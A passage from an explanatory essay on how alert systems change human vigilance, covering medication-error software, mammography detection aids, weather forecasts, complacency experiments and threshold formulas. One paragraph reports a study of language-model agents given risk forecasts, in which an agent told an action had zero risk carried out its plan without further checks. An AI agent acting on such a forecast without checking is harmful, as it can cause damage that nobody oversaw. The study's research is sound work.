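Students overlooked far more errors when the software missed them than when they had no software, in both short scenarios (79.2% compared with 45.8%) and long ones (75.0% compared with 48.3%). Interrupting the students made no measurable difference. Because the researchers assigned scenarios to conditions at random, the errors that the software missed were no harder on average than the others. Each student worked under every condition, so differences in ability cannot explain the result.

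The students could have found the errors, since they had a standard drug reference a click away. The instructions told them that alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect" and that they should always check, but this was evidently not enough. The instructions did not explain which kinds of error the software looked for, so students could not tell which checks they still had to do themselves.

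The 77.8% figure still needs careful interpretation, mainly because of the false alarms. Every time the software missed the real error, it also warned about a safe medicine, and in 64.3% of those scenarios the student left the safe medicine out. Some students may have thought they had found the problem once they had dealt with that alert, and others may have taken it as evidence that the software was working. The experiment had no condition in which the software missed an error and gave no alert at all, so it cannot separate the effect of the silence from that of the false alarm.

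The comparison condition may also make the effect look larger. When the checks were off, the researchers told students so and advised them to use the drug reference to find errors. That reminder probably made them more careful than a doctor who works without software. If so, the miss rate without software would be higher than 49.1% in ordinary practice, and the increase caused by software that fails to give an alert would be smaller.

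Every scenario also contained an error, whereas most real prescriptions are harmless. People who expect errors may search harder, with or without software, so it is hard to say whether the difference would be larger or smaller in real prescribing. Only seven of the 120 students had any training in electronic prescribing, and no patient could come to harm. An experienced doctor might recognize a dangerous combination on sight, whatever the software did. The experiment is good evidence that software can make prescribers worse at finding the errors it misses. But it gives a poor estimate of how much worse practicing doctors become, and Lyell and colleagues warn against applying the size of the effect to hospitals.

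### A mammogram with no marks

In an earlier UK breast screening trial, 50 practicing clinicians read films from 180 cases twice, once with software that marked suspicious areas and once without it. The marks made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how the clinicians behaved when it failed.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases. Thirty contained cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those, marking only the wrong areas in some and nothing in the rest. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the software's marks. They did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks.

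| Correct decisions | 20 readers with marks | 19 other readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers that it marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers that it left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases that it left unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Senior readers who reviewed the cancers afterward thought six were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, the readers with marks recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers for further tests, compared with 54% for the readers without marks.

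This comparison is weaker than the one in the prescribing experiment because the two groups contained different people, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Readers with marks did somewhat worse even on cancers the software marked correctly, where the marks should have helped. This 9-point gap was not statistically significant, but it could mean that the group was generally less inclined to recall patients. Subtracting it from the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers would leave about 16 points attributable to the missing marks. Poorer qualifications probably weren't the cause, since 12 of the 20 readers with marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without.

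When the software had marked nothing, readers who could see this recalled fewer women with cancer and fewer healthy women. The drop among healthy women suggests that readers counted the missing marks as evidence of health. In an earlier evaluation, the software had placed an average of about two marks on each case, and most were wrong. Unmarked cases were therefore unusual, and readers could easily have found them more informative than marked ones.

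This could happen in two ways. A reader who sees no marks might end her search too early and never notice the cancer. Or she might notice something ambiguous and decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues think both may have happened. In the second case, readers would have been using the software to help diagnose what they saw, although its makers designed it only to draw attention to things they might overlook. Lyell and colleagues describe another possibility from human-factors research, "looking but not seeing", in which people open the information that would expose an error but fail to take it in. Making people look for longer would help only when they would otherwise end their search too early.

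### When the first reader is an AI

Breast screening programs often have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested what happens when an AI system replaces the first reader. The cases came from 220 women and included 95 cancers. The first reader was the AI in half of the readings and one of five radiologists in the other half. The second reader, always a radiologist, saw the first reader's marks, could accept, reject or add to them, and made the final decision.

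The researchers also randomized whether the second reader knew who had made the first reader's marks, but the marks were always visible. Everyone saw another reader's opinion before making a final decision, so the study has no unaided miss rate.

With each breast counted separately, the first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings. The second reader found 20 of these cancers and missed the other 32, or 62%. When the first reader had correctly marked a cancer, the second reader rejected the mark in only 13 of 316 readings, or 4%. Much of that difference may be because cancers that one reader misses are harder for the next one to see. Without unaided readings for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of it comes from the missing marks.

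The AI also can't be blamed for all 32 shared misses, because a radiologist read first in many of those cases. The paper does not divide them by type of first reader, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If the cancers were split evenly between the two arrangements, the final sensitivities imply about 27 missed cancers when the AI read first and 17 or 18 when a radiologist did. All 13 rejected marks came from the AI, so subtracting them leaves about 14 shared misses with the AI, compared with about 18 with a radiologist. The AI and the radiologists were about equally sensitive as first readers, so these figures don't suggest that second readers were misled more by a lack of marks from the AI than by a lack of marks from a colleague.

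Disclosing the first reader's identity to second readers raised the rate at which they corrected mistakes from 13.6% to 19.1%. The abstract describes this as the effect of disclosing that the first reader was an AI, but the results section describes it as the effect of disclosing the identity of either kind of reader, so the increase may not be specific to AI.

Second readers removed 193 false alarms and found 20 missed cancers. According to the paper, their extra skepticism toward the AI was mainly due to the removal of its false alarms. Disclosure therefore seems to make people question the AI's marks, but there is little evidence that it makes them search the areas the AI left unmarked. Second readers rejected 13 correct AI marks, seven when they knew the source and six when they did not.

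### Forecasts that are too mild

People in these experiments knew that researchers were watching them, but weather forecasts offer evidence from everyday life. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, in *Fatal Errors* (2023), compared US death records with weather forecasts over twelve years and found that deaths rose when a forecast was milder than the weather that followed. Forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce deaths by a corresponding amount.

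A forecast that understates the heat resembles a missing heat alert. Someone who expects an ordinary summer day has less reason to postpone outdoor work or check on an elderly neighbor. The study measures real deaths across a whole country, which no laboratory experiment can do. But death records do not show who saw the forecast or what they did because of it. The study also compares wrong forecasts with accurate ones, so it shows that errors increase deaths, but not that people would have been safer with no forecast. Laboratory experiments can test that by including an unaided condition.

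### How much reliance is too much

Deciding to stop checking can be reasonable even if the person then overlooks a hazard. Suppose a check takes one minute and finds half of the hazards that the system missed. With the 90% system in the earlier example, the residual risk is 1 in 9,500, so people must check for about 320 hours to find one hazard. With the 60% system, the residual risk is 1 in 2,400, and they need about 80 hours. Preventing a death might justify 320 hours of checking, though preventing a mild rash hardly would. Whether the time is well spent also depends on what else people could do with it.

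Reliance is excessive when people check less than the residual risk warrants. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be rational to treat the absence of marks as evidence, especially when so many marks are distracting. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) write of operators' "apparent over-reliance". The word "apparent" is useful because a bad outcome alone does not show that someone relied too much.

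The experiments allow a more direct test, because the researchers knew exactly how often there was a danger when no alert came. The risks below are calculated from the experiments' designs. For the prescribing experiment, the risk is per medicine. The six scenarios with software contained 28 medicines, six of them dangerous. The software gave alerts for three dangerous medicines and three safe ones, so three of the 22 medicines without an alert were dangerous.

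| Experiment | Risk before | Risk when silent | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, false alarms only | 50% | 0% | Kept watching the gauge |
| Dixon and colleagues, misses only | 50% | 44% | Overlooked only 5% of the missed failures |
| Wiczorek and colleagues, a quarter of alerts wrong | 50% | 10% | Did not rely on the green cue |
| Lyell and colleagues | 21% | 14% | Overlooked 78% of errors, compared with 49% unaided |
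| Alberdi and colleagues | 50% | 33% | Recalled 21% of unmarked cancers, compared with 46% unaided |

In the first and third rows, people relied too little on the system. Students in the digit experiment would have scored better by always following the cues than they did by combining the cues with their own judgment. In the second row, silence was almost no evidence of safety, and students rightly kept checking. Their steering suffered, but they found nearly every failure that the system missed. In the last two rows, silence was weak evidence of safety, but people treated it as much stronger.

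People in the first three rows had good information about the system. The researchers told the students in the gauge experiment which error to expect, and in both laboratories people learned after every trial whether they had been right. The medical students' researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check. The description did not include the software's miss rate, which was 50%. The published procedure mentions no feedback after each scenario. Students who believed the description would have expected silence to be a much better sign of safety than it was.

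The mammogram readers had learned about their software from the earlier trial. Each set of 60 cases in that trial had only one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so the risk of cancer in an unmarked case was between 8% and 25%. In the new set it was 33%. The researchers deliberately did not tell readers about the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterward, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer of them were distracting. Something similar could happen in a clinic if a software update or a change in the patients made misses more common and nobody told the staff.

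People thus seem to rely on an alert system according to what they could observe or were told about it, and they misjudge how much to rely on it when that information is poor. This explanation is tentative because the experiments differ in many other ways. But most users of alert systems seldom find out what the system missed, so they are more like the medical students and film readers than the students with the gauge.

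Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, make the stronger claim that clinicians tend to treat a missing alert or a low-risk score as positive evidence of safety, regardless of what they know about how often the system misses. They propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for this tendency. They expect it to grow as clinicians come to trust a system, and to be strongest when clinicians are busy and want a reason to stop looking. They also argue that the resulting harm is hard to trace, because an incident report would record only that the clinician had overlooked something.

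The proposal is based on a review of 52 publications and includes no new data. Karraz and Shahin describe it as a concept that nobody has yet validated. It also overlaps more than they suggest with automation bias, the tendency to let a computer's output replace one's own checks. They distinguish the two by saying that automation bias requires an active recommendation, but Lyell and colleagues use a definition that already includes failing to notice a problem because no alert appeared.

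A second argument for treating people's response to the absence of an alert separately is that common remedies don't affect it. A hospital might require radiologists to write down their own opinion before seeing what the AI has flagged. Karraz and Shahin argue that such a rule does nothing when the AI flags nothing, because no output triggers it. But a rule that applied only to flagged cases would reveal which cases the AI had flagged. To work as intended, the rule would have to cover every case, including those the AI didn't flag.

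The proposal's distinctive claim is that people trust silence regardless of what they know about the miss rate. The gauge experiment is evidence against the simplest form of this claim, because students who knew that their system missed failures checked for them and found 95%. Unlike doctors, though, those students had a single gauge to watch and got a result every 30 seconds. A fair test would be to give clinicians the same cases and the same software, tell different groups different miss rates, and measure whether those who expect more misses find more of them.

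## When better detection reduces harm and when it does not

Suppose a prescribing program gives an alert for 60 of every 100 dangerous orders. If doctors behaved like the students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, they would overlook 8.3% of the 60 orders with an alert and 77.8% of the 40 without one, for a total of 36 (5 plus 31). Without the program they would overlook 49. The program would therefore prevent 13 errors, even though doctors check less carefully when it gives no alert.

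The same calculation works for any alert system. With s for the sensitivity, a for the alerted miss rate and m for the silent miss rate, it is:

share of hazards overlooked = s × a + (1 − s) × m

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi derived this equation in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003) for clinicians who read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. The equation treats every overlooked hazard as equally harmful and leaves out the harm caused by false alarms.

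| Out of 100 hazards | No system | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked despite an alert | – | 5 | 7 |
| Overlooked when the system is silent | – | 31 | 8 |
| Total overlooked | 49 | 36 | 15 |

Strigini and colleagues point out that even a perfect predictor would leave 8 hazards in 100 overlooked, because people sometimes fail to act on a correct alert. At 90% sensitivity, halving the share of hazards that the program misses would prevent between 3 and 4 more errors per 100 hazards, and so would halving the share that doctors overlook despite an alert.

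A system reduces misses once its sensitivity exceeds a break-even point of (m − u)/(m − a), where u is the unaided miss rate. For the prescribing figures this is 28.7/69.5, or about 41%. The software in the experiment had a sensitivity of 50%, and students who used it overlooked 305 of 694 errors, or 44%, compared with 49% without it. If doctors working without software are less careful than those students were, the break-even point is lower. At an unaided miss rate of 60%, it would be about 26%.

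The benefit and the harm fall on different patients. At 60% sensitivity, the alerts protect about 24 patients whose dangerous orders doctors would otherwise have overlooked. But doctors also miss dangerous orders for about 11 other patients because no alert appears, and they would have caught those orders without the system. A hospital that looks only at the total would see 13 fewer errors and might never learn that the system had contributed to these 11.

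### If people stop checking altogether

Nobody who designs a new system knows its silent miss rate in advance. A cautious designer can assume the worst, which is that people stop checking when no alert comes and overlook every hazard that the system misses. The silent miss rate is then 100%, and the total is s × a + (1 − s). This is no higher than the unaided miss rate as long as:

s ≥ (1 − u) / (1 − a)

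For the prescribing figures, the minimum sensitivity is 50.9/91.7, or about 56%. A program with 60% sensitivity would therefore prevent some errors even if doctors stopped checking entirely, but the error rate would fall only from 49% to 45%.

The requirement is much stricter for experts. If they overlook only 5% of hazards on their own and 1% when alerted, the system needs a sensitivity of at least 96% to avoid increasing the share they overlook in the worst case, where they stop checking for themselves. With 90% sensitivity, that share would more than double, to almost 11%.

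Experts are unlikely to stop checking completely, so it also helps to ask how far their checking could slip before the system did net harm. With the 90% system, their silent miss rate could rise from 5% to 41%, but with a 60% system it could rise only to 11%. A system that would clearly help novices can therefore harm experts' patients after quite a small loss of vigilance, because the experts had few misses for it to prevent.

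### When a better version makes things worse

Both calculations hold people's behavior fixed while the sensitivity changes. But suppose a program with 60% sensitivity has a silent miss rate of 50%, because doctors still check many of the orders it does not flag, and doctors overlook 25% of dangerous orders in total. A new version raises the sensitivity to 70%, but doctors trust it so much more that the silent miss rate rises to 80%. They now overlook 30% of dangerous orders, so more of these orders reach patients even though the program flags 10 more in every 100.

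A general condition follows from writing the total as a + (1 − s)(m − a). If the alerted miss rate stays the same, moving from an old version to a new one reduces the total only when:

(1 − s_new)(m_new − a) < (1 − s_old)(m_old − a)

The term m − a is the extra danger of a hazard when no alert comes. The new program cuts the share of hazards without an alert from 40% to 30%, so the gain disappears if the extra danger grows by a third, from 41.7 to 55.6 percentage points. This happens when the silent miss rate reaches about 64%. The new program's rate is 80%, well above that limit.

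Larger improvements are safer because the silent miss rate cannot exceed 100%. From the same starting point, a version with 82% sensitivity would reduce the total even if doctors stopped checking. If the silent miss rate were already 77.8%, as in the prescribing experiment, improving sensitivity from 60% to 70% would guarantee a gain, since doctors would have little checking left to give up. A new version is most likely to increase the total when it is only modestly better and doctors using the old one still check carefully.

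### Whether reliance grows with reliability

Better detection can increase harm only if people check less as the system improves. Human-factors researchers call insufficient monitoring of automation "complacency", and many of their experiments use a flight simulation in which people do several tasks at once. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, asked 24 people to steer with a joystick and manage fuel while an automated system monitored four gauges. The system corrected any fault it detected. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

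In one experiment, the system always detected 87.5% of faults for some people and always 56.25% for others. For the rest, it switched between these levels every ten minutes. People with the switching system soon found more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with a steady system found far fewer. The average detection rate was the same in both conditions, so the system's steadiness seems to have made people stop looking. The researchers had predicted this because they believed people form an early opinion of a device and stop questioning it if nothing changes.

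People with the steady 87.5% system did not detect significantly fewer of the faults it missed than people with the steady 56.25% system. This is evidence against a simple rule that reliance grows with sensitivity, but it is weak because the comparison included only part of a small group. The better system also left people only two faults to find every ten minutes, instead of seven. Its users would have had to overlook those faults at more than 3.5 times the other group's rate for more faults to go unnoticed in total.

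Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported results from 40 people in the same kind of simulation. The difference between steady and switching systems appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch, and they then found the faults the system had missed very efficiently. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also gives attention the central role. The silent miss rate therefore depends on how busy people are as well as on the system, and a rate measured in a quiet test room may underestimate the rate on a crowded ward.

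Other experiments did find that the level of reliability matters. May and colleagues reported in 1993 that people detected more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, concluded that with highly reliable systems, a more complex task and long experience may severely impair people's ability to notice unexpected states. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, examined the same factors in two studies and found that people who trusted the system more tended to monitor it less effectively.

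Many such experiments are limited because the system fails repeatedly and people learn to expect it. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) examined the first failure instead. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control plant with an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials and then, without warning, gave either no advice or wrong advice. When the advice was missing, people took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. But these participants could see that the aid had given no advice, whereas people who see no alert usually cannot tell that anything is missing.

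Two experiments suggest that people don't rely more on an alert system's silence when it misses fewer events. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students track a moving drill on a screen while a tone told them when a cart in a hidden window was ready. Four versions of the system were equally good at separating ready carts from unready ones but had different thresholds, so they detected between 67% and 91% of ready carts. Students opened the hidden window without a tone about equally often with all four versions.

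Zuniga and colleagues suggest that students had no reason to check less because checking took almost no effort. Another possible explanation is that fewer misses and more false alarms had opposite effects on reliance, which may have canceled out. The versions that missed fewer carts also gave more false alarms, with the rate rising from 3% to 15% of unready carts. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the effects of moving a threshold than to the effects of building a better predictor.

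The other result comes from radiology. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which seven radiologists read mammograms without computer marks and with four sets of marks of varying accuracy. Less accurate marks led the radiologists to miss more cancers in unmarked areas. This is the opposite of what we would expect if radiologists relied more on marks that were more accurate. Poor marks may have distracted them from the rest of the image.

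Outside the laboratory, people may not notice that a system has improved. Strigini and colleagues make this point about mammogram readers, who see few cancers and very few that the software misses. Someone who reads 5,000 cases a year, with a hazard in 1 case in 1,000, sees about five hazards a year. A system that detects 60% of hazards misses two of those five, while one that detects 90% misses about one every two years. Nobody could reliably tell the two systems apart by the misses they see. An announcement that the new version is better, or an obvious drop in false alarms, would probably change people's behavior sooner.

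These experiments support the idea that steady performance and competing work make people check less, but they do not establish how fast the silent miss rate rises with sensitivity, so nobody should assume a particular curve. A buyer can calculate how much the rate could rise before a new version did more harm than the old one, and judge whether such a rise is plausible.

A study of AI agents offers a loose parallel. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a forecast of the risks of each planned action. Greater use of the forecasts did not consistently make the agents safer. In one recorded run, an agent received a zero-risk forecast and carried out its plan without checking further, though a single run cannot show how common this was.

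### Rare hazards are easier to overlook

People may miss more hazards in cases without an alert even if they don't trust the system at all. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything seem to give up each search sooner.

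An alert system makes hazards rarer among the cases where it is silent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases contain a hazard, and the system has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. It is silent in 865 cases, and 10 of those contain a hazard, which is 1.2% compared with 10% of all cases. If people behaved like the volunteers, their miss rate in the silent cases would rise from 16% to nearly 30%. Telling them not to trust the system would not prevent this, because hazards really are rarer in those cases.

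People miss fewer hazards in the cases with an alert because hazards are common there. Of those 135 cases, 90 contain a hazard, and the volunteers missed only 7% of tools when half of the images had one. With these rates, the model predicts that people overlook 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 9% of hazards, compared with 16% without the system. The rarity effect therefore makes people more likely to miss a hazard when there is no alert, but they still miss fewer hazards overall with this system than without it.

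This example uses laboratory rates from a different task, and it assumes that people experience silent cases as a separate stream. A radiologist with separate lists of flagged and unflagged scans does experience them that way, but a doctor who sees an occasional alert among hundreds of orders may instead get used to the overall frequency of errors. The example also stops at about 1 hazard in 100 cases. Many alert systems look for far rarer hazards, and the volunteers' results do not show whether the miss rate keeps climbing as hazards become that rare.

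The same effect makes a system harder to evaluate. Strigini and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, but researchers include a much higher proportion of cancers in their trials to keep the trials short. They add that this may change how readers perform. All three miss rates in the model could be higher in practice than in a trial, possibly by different amounts.

### When people and software miss the same hazards

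In the prescribing experiment, the errors that the software missed were no harder than the rest. In practice, people and software often find the same hazards difficult. For a person and a system that look for a hazard separately, Strigini and colleagues write the share that both miss as:

share both miss = (share the system misses) × (share people miss) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two have difficulty with the same cases. It is positive if they tend to miss the same hazards, negative if each tends to catch what the other misses, and zero if their misses are unrelated.

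Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, provide the figures for an example. They reanalyzed the UK breast screening trial and graded each of its 60 cancers by the share of clinicians who missed it without the software. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 that at least half of the clinicians missed. (Elsewhere the paper counts 45 correctly marked cancers instead of 41, so these figures are approximate.)

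Working alone, most of the clinicians missed about 10% of the easier cancers and 71% of the difficult ones, or 25% overall. The software missed 32%. If the clinicians' misses were unrelated to the software's, both would miss the same 8% of cancers. If the misses were unrelated only within each level of difficulty, both would miss the same 14%. The covariance is the difference between these two figures, about 6 percentage points.

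The model still works when misses are correlated, but only if the miss rates are measured on the hazards that the real system catches and misses. The table below shows how much this can matter by varying which hazards the system catches. In every row, the system has 60% sensitivity, and people overlook 49% of hazards when working alone and 8.3% when they get an alert.

| | People keep checking as if they had no system | People stop checking when there is no alert |
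|---|---|---|
| System mostly catches what people would catch anyway | 36% overlooked | 45% overlooked |
| Misses are unrelated | 25% overlooked | 45% overlooked |
| System mostly catches what people would overlook | 12% overlooked | 45% overlooked |

In the top row, people working alone would overlook 30% of the hazards that the system catches and 78% of those it misses. In the bottom row, the figures are 70% and 18%. A system that complements people, as in the bottom row, is by far the most useful, but relying on it can also do the most harm, because people are good at finding the hazards it misses. A system that shares people's weaknesses, as in the top row, is less useful, but relying on it does less harm, because people would have overlooked most of its misses anyway.

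Every system in the table has a sensitivity of 60%, so a buyer cannot use sensitivity to tell them apart. Comparing them requires testing people and each system separately on the same hazards and counting the hazards that both miss. The results also show where reliance needs the most attention. If a system complements its users well, a hospital should put more effort into keeping those users alert, even though such a system seems to need alert users the least.

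### Help for weaker readers and harm for stronger ones

Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the UK trial had found no significant average effect because gains and losses had canceled out. They scored each clinician's unaided skill as the share of cancers recalled for further tests minus the share of healthy cases recalled. They then statistically modeled how the software's effect varied with this skill and with how hard the cancer was to detect.

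The 44 less skilled clinicians detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with the software than without it (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most skilled detected 14.5 points fewer of the difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7). Because the gain applied to nearly 2,000 readings and the loss to only 90, the first group made about 32 more detections and the second about 13 fewer. A different mix of clinicians and cancers could have made the average effect clearly positive or clearly negative.

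This pattern fits the worst-case calculation, in which experts have less to gain from a system and more to lose. In their chapter, Alberdi and colleagues cite similar results from Galletta and colleagues' study of spelling and grammar checkers, in which errors the software missed did more damage to the work of people with better language skills.

There is reason for caution about the harmful effect, however, because the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the results, and the effect depends on six people. Some of those six may also have scored well without the software partly by luck. They detected 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, compared with 29% for the others. If that whole difference were luck, it would disappear on another reading, accounting for 11 of the 14.5 points. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck mattered much, because clinicians' skill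 scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they detected. This makes luck a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

It is also unclear whether missing marks caused the loss. The software missed most of the difficult cancers, but the researchers found no significant average effect either for the cancers it marked correctly or for the others. Their model estimated the largest drop for the very strongest readers on correctly marked cancers, which cannot be explained by readers taking a missing mark as a sign of safety.

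The chapter by Alberdi and colleagues analyses the same trial in more detail and gives better evidence about the marks themselves. It covers 5,839 reading forms, on which clinicians had drawn the areas that concerned them in 59 cancer cases. When clinicians used the software, they were more likely to examine a cancer that it had marked and to judge it malignant. They were less likely to notice an unmarked cancer or to judge it malignant. Because the same people read the same cases with and without the software, this comparison avoids the main weakness of the group's earlier study, which compared different readers.

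The forms also showed that in about 13.5% of the correct recalls, the clinician had been worried about a harmless area and had not identified the cancer. This share was similar with and without the software. A study that records only whether clinicians recalled the patient counts these cases as detected cancers, so it understates how often clinicians overlook the cancer itself.

Taplin and colleagues found the same two effects when 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without software. With the software, the radiologists detected more of the visible cancers it marked and fewer of those it left unmarked. These effects are the two terms of the model, and their balance depends on how many cancers fall into each group. In routine screening at 43 US centers, Fenton and colleagues found that software hardly improved cancer detection. That result could mean that the gains and losses balanced,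 or equally that the software mostly marked cancers radiologists had already seen.

### Which hazards to improve first

A more sensitive alert system may prevent less harm than a less sensitive one, because the effect of an alert varies between cases. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures for mammogram reading. In their example, nine in ten cancers are easy and the rest are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones.

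| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers overlook when the software marks the cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Readers overlook when the software misses it | 18% | 90% |

With this software, readers overlook 18.9% of all cancers. Its makers could cut the software's own misses to a tenth of their current number, either among easy cancers or among difficult ones. By the same figures, improving detection of easy cancers would raise the software's overall sensitivity from 89.6% to 95.3% but lower the share of cancers that readers overlook only to 18.7%. Improving detection of difficult cancers would raise sensitivity only to 93.3% but lower the share overlooked to 17.1%. This second option would prevent about eight times as many reader misses, because a mark helps readers little with easy cancers and a great deal with difficult ones.

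A designer should therefore look for hazards that are reasonably common, that the system often misses, and that people overlook much less often with an alert than without one. Strigini and colleagues warn that a large difference between the miss rates with and without an alert does not prove that alerts help. A group of "difficult" cancers may contain some that both readers and software usually find and others that both usually miss. The difference would then be large even if readers ignored the software's marks, and marking more of those cancers would not help readers find them. To test whether alerts help, researchers have to show the same hazards with and without an alert, or randomly choose which ones get an alert, as the prescribing experiment did.

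## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

Once the predictor is as good as its designer can make it, someone has to choose the threshold. The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the consequences of each mistake and on how people behave with and without an alert, so nobody can determine it from the software's accuracy alone.

### One curve, many thresholds

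At each threshold, a system has one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these against each other for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, while a better predictor has a higher curve. For a system that alerts at random, the curve is a diagonal line, because it flags the same share of hazardous and harmless cases.

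The table shows five points on the curve of the 90% system from the earlier example, with 100 hazards in 100,000 cases. Its figures are based on the common simplification that the scores of hazardous and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra hazard caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 44% | 100 | – |
| 1% | 73% | 999 | 31 |
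| 5% | 90% | 4,995 | 230 |
| 10% | 95% | 9,990 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 98% | 19,980 | 3,200 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Near the top of the table, catching one more hazard adds about 30 false alarms, and near the bottom it adds thousands. A designer has to decide how many more false alarms to accept for each additional hazard caught.

### When an alert is worth its cost

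Suppose that a case with a certain score has probability p of containing the hazard. Let C be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss when someone overlooks a hazard, with a and m again standing for the alerted and silent miss rates. If the system gives an alert, the expected cost is (1 − p)C for the chance of a false alarm, plus p × a × L for the chance that the hazard is real and the person overlooks it anyway. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is p × m × L. The alert is the cheaper choice when:

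p > C / (C + (m − a)L)

Only the ratio of L to C matters, so the designer can measure both in money, minutes or harm to patients. C should include the time people spend reading a false alarm and whatever they do because of it. For example, students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues often left out a safe medicine after a false alarm about it.

The table uses that experiment's miss rates, with C = 100 and L = 100,000.

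| Miss rate assumed when no alert comes | Reduction in the miss rate from an alert | Alert when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, 49.1% | 40.8 points | 0.24% (1 in 409) |
| Silent, 77.8% | 69.5 points | 0.14% (1 in 696) |

The threshold should be based on the silent miss rate, which is how often doctors miss a problem when the software is running but gives no alert, because that is the situation a doctor is in without the alert. Doctors who take silence as a sign of safety miss more than they would without the software, so an alert prevents more harm than a comparison with unaided doctors would suggest. The more doctors rely on silence, the lower the threshold should be.

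In the 90% system, a designer who used the unaided rate would choose a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 3.8% and a sensitivity of 88%. Using the silent rate gives a lower threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and a sensitivity of 91%. The lower threshold produces about 1,800 more false alarms per 100,000 cases and catches about three more hazards, two of which doctors would otherwise have overlooked. It reduces the total cost of false alarms and overlooked hazards by less than 3%, because total cost changes slowly near the best threshold. A designer who valued an overlooked hazard at a tenth of its true cost would choose a threshold that raised the total by about 45%. Agreeing on L and C therefore deserves more effort than measuring the silent miss rate to the nearest percentage point.

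The miss rates in the formula should also come from cases near the threshold, because a small change in the threshold affects only those cases. The average difference in miss rates across all hazards may be much larger or smaller.

### When extra alerts make people miss more

The formula treats each case separately, so it leaves out any effect that one more false alarm has on how people respond to other alerts. But false alarms may lead people to ignore alerts, which would raise the alerted miss rate for every hazard the system catches. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect.

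Lowering the threshold of the 90% system until its sensitivity is 95% would double the false alarms to 9,990. With the prescribing experiment's miss rates, doctors would overlook about 3.5 fewer hazards in 100. If the extra false alarms raised the alerted miss rate from 8.3% to 12%, that gain would disappear. Each percentage point added to the alerted miss rate means almost one more missed hazard per 100,000 cases, which works out to about 19 per extra false alarm. The designer could add this to C, making it 119 instead of 100, but would need to know how quickly people stop responding.

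*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarizes two early laboratory studies, both from 1995, of how people respond to alerts that are sometimes false. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alerts were correct, but markedly more slowly when only 25% were. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested alerts that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alerts that were correct, a pattern called probability matching. Only about 10% responded to nearly all alerts or nearly none.

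Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alerts from false ones. If 75% of alerts are correct, a person who responds to all of them makes the right choice 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time.

Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. Containers passed a control point about six times a minute, and a red or green light indicated whether each one was faulty. Meanwhile, the students did arithmetic to order chemicals. The alert system always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones, but the researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alerts were correct, depending on the group. Students learned these figures through practice and from a written summary.

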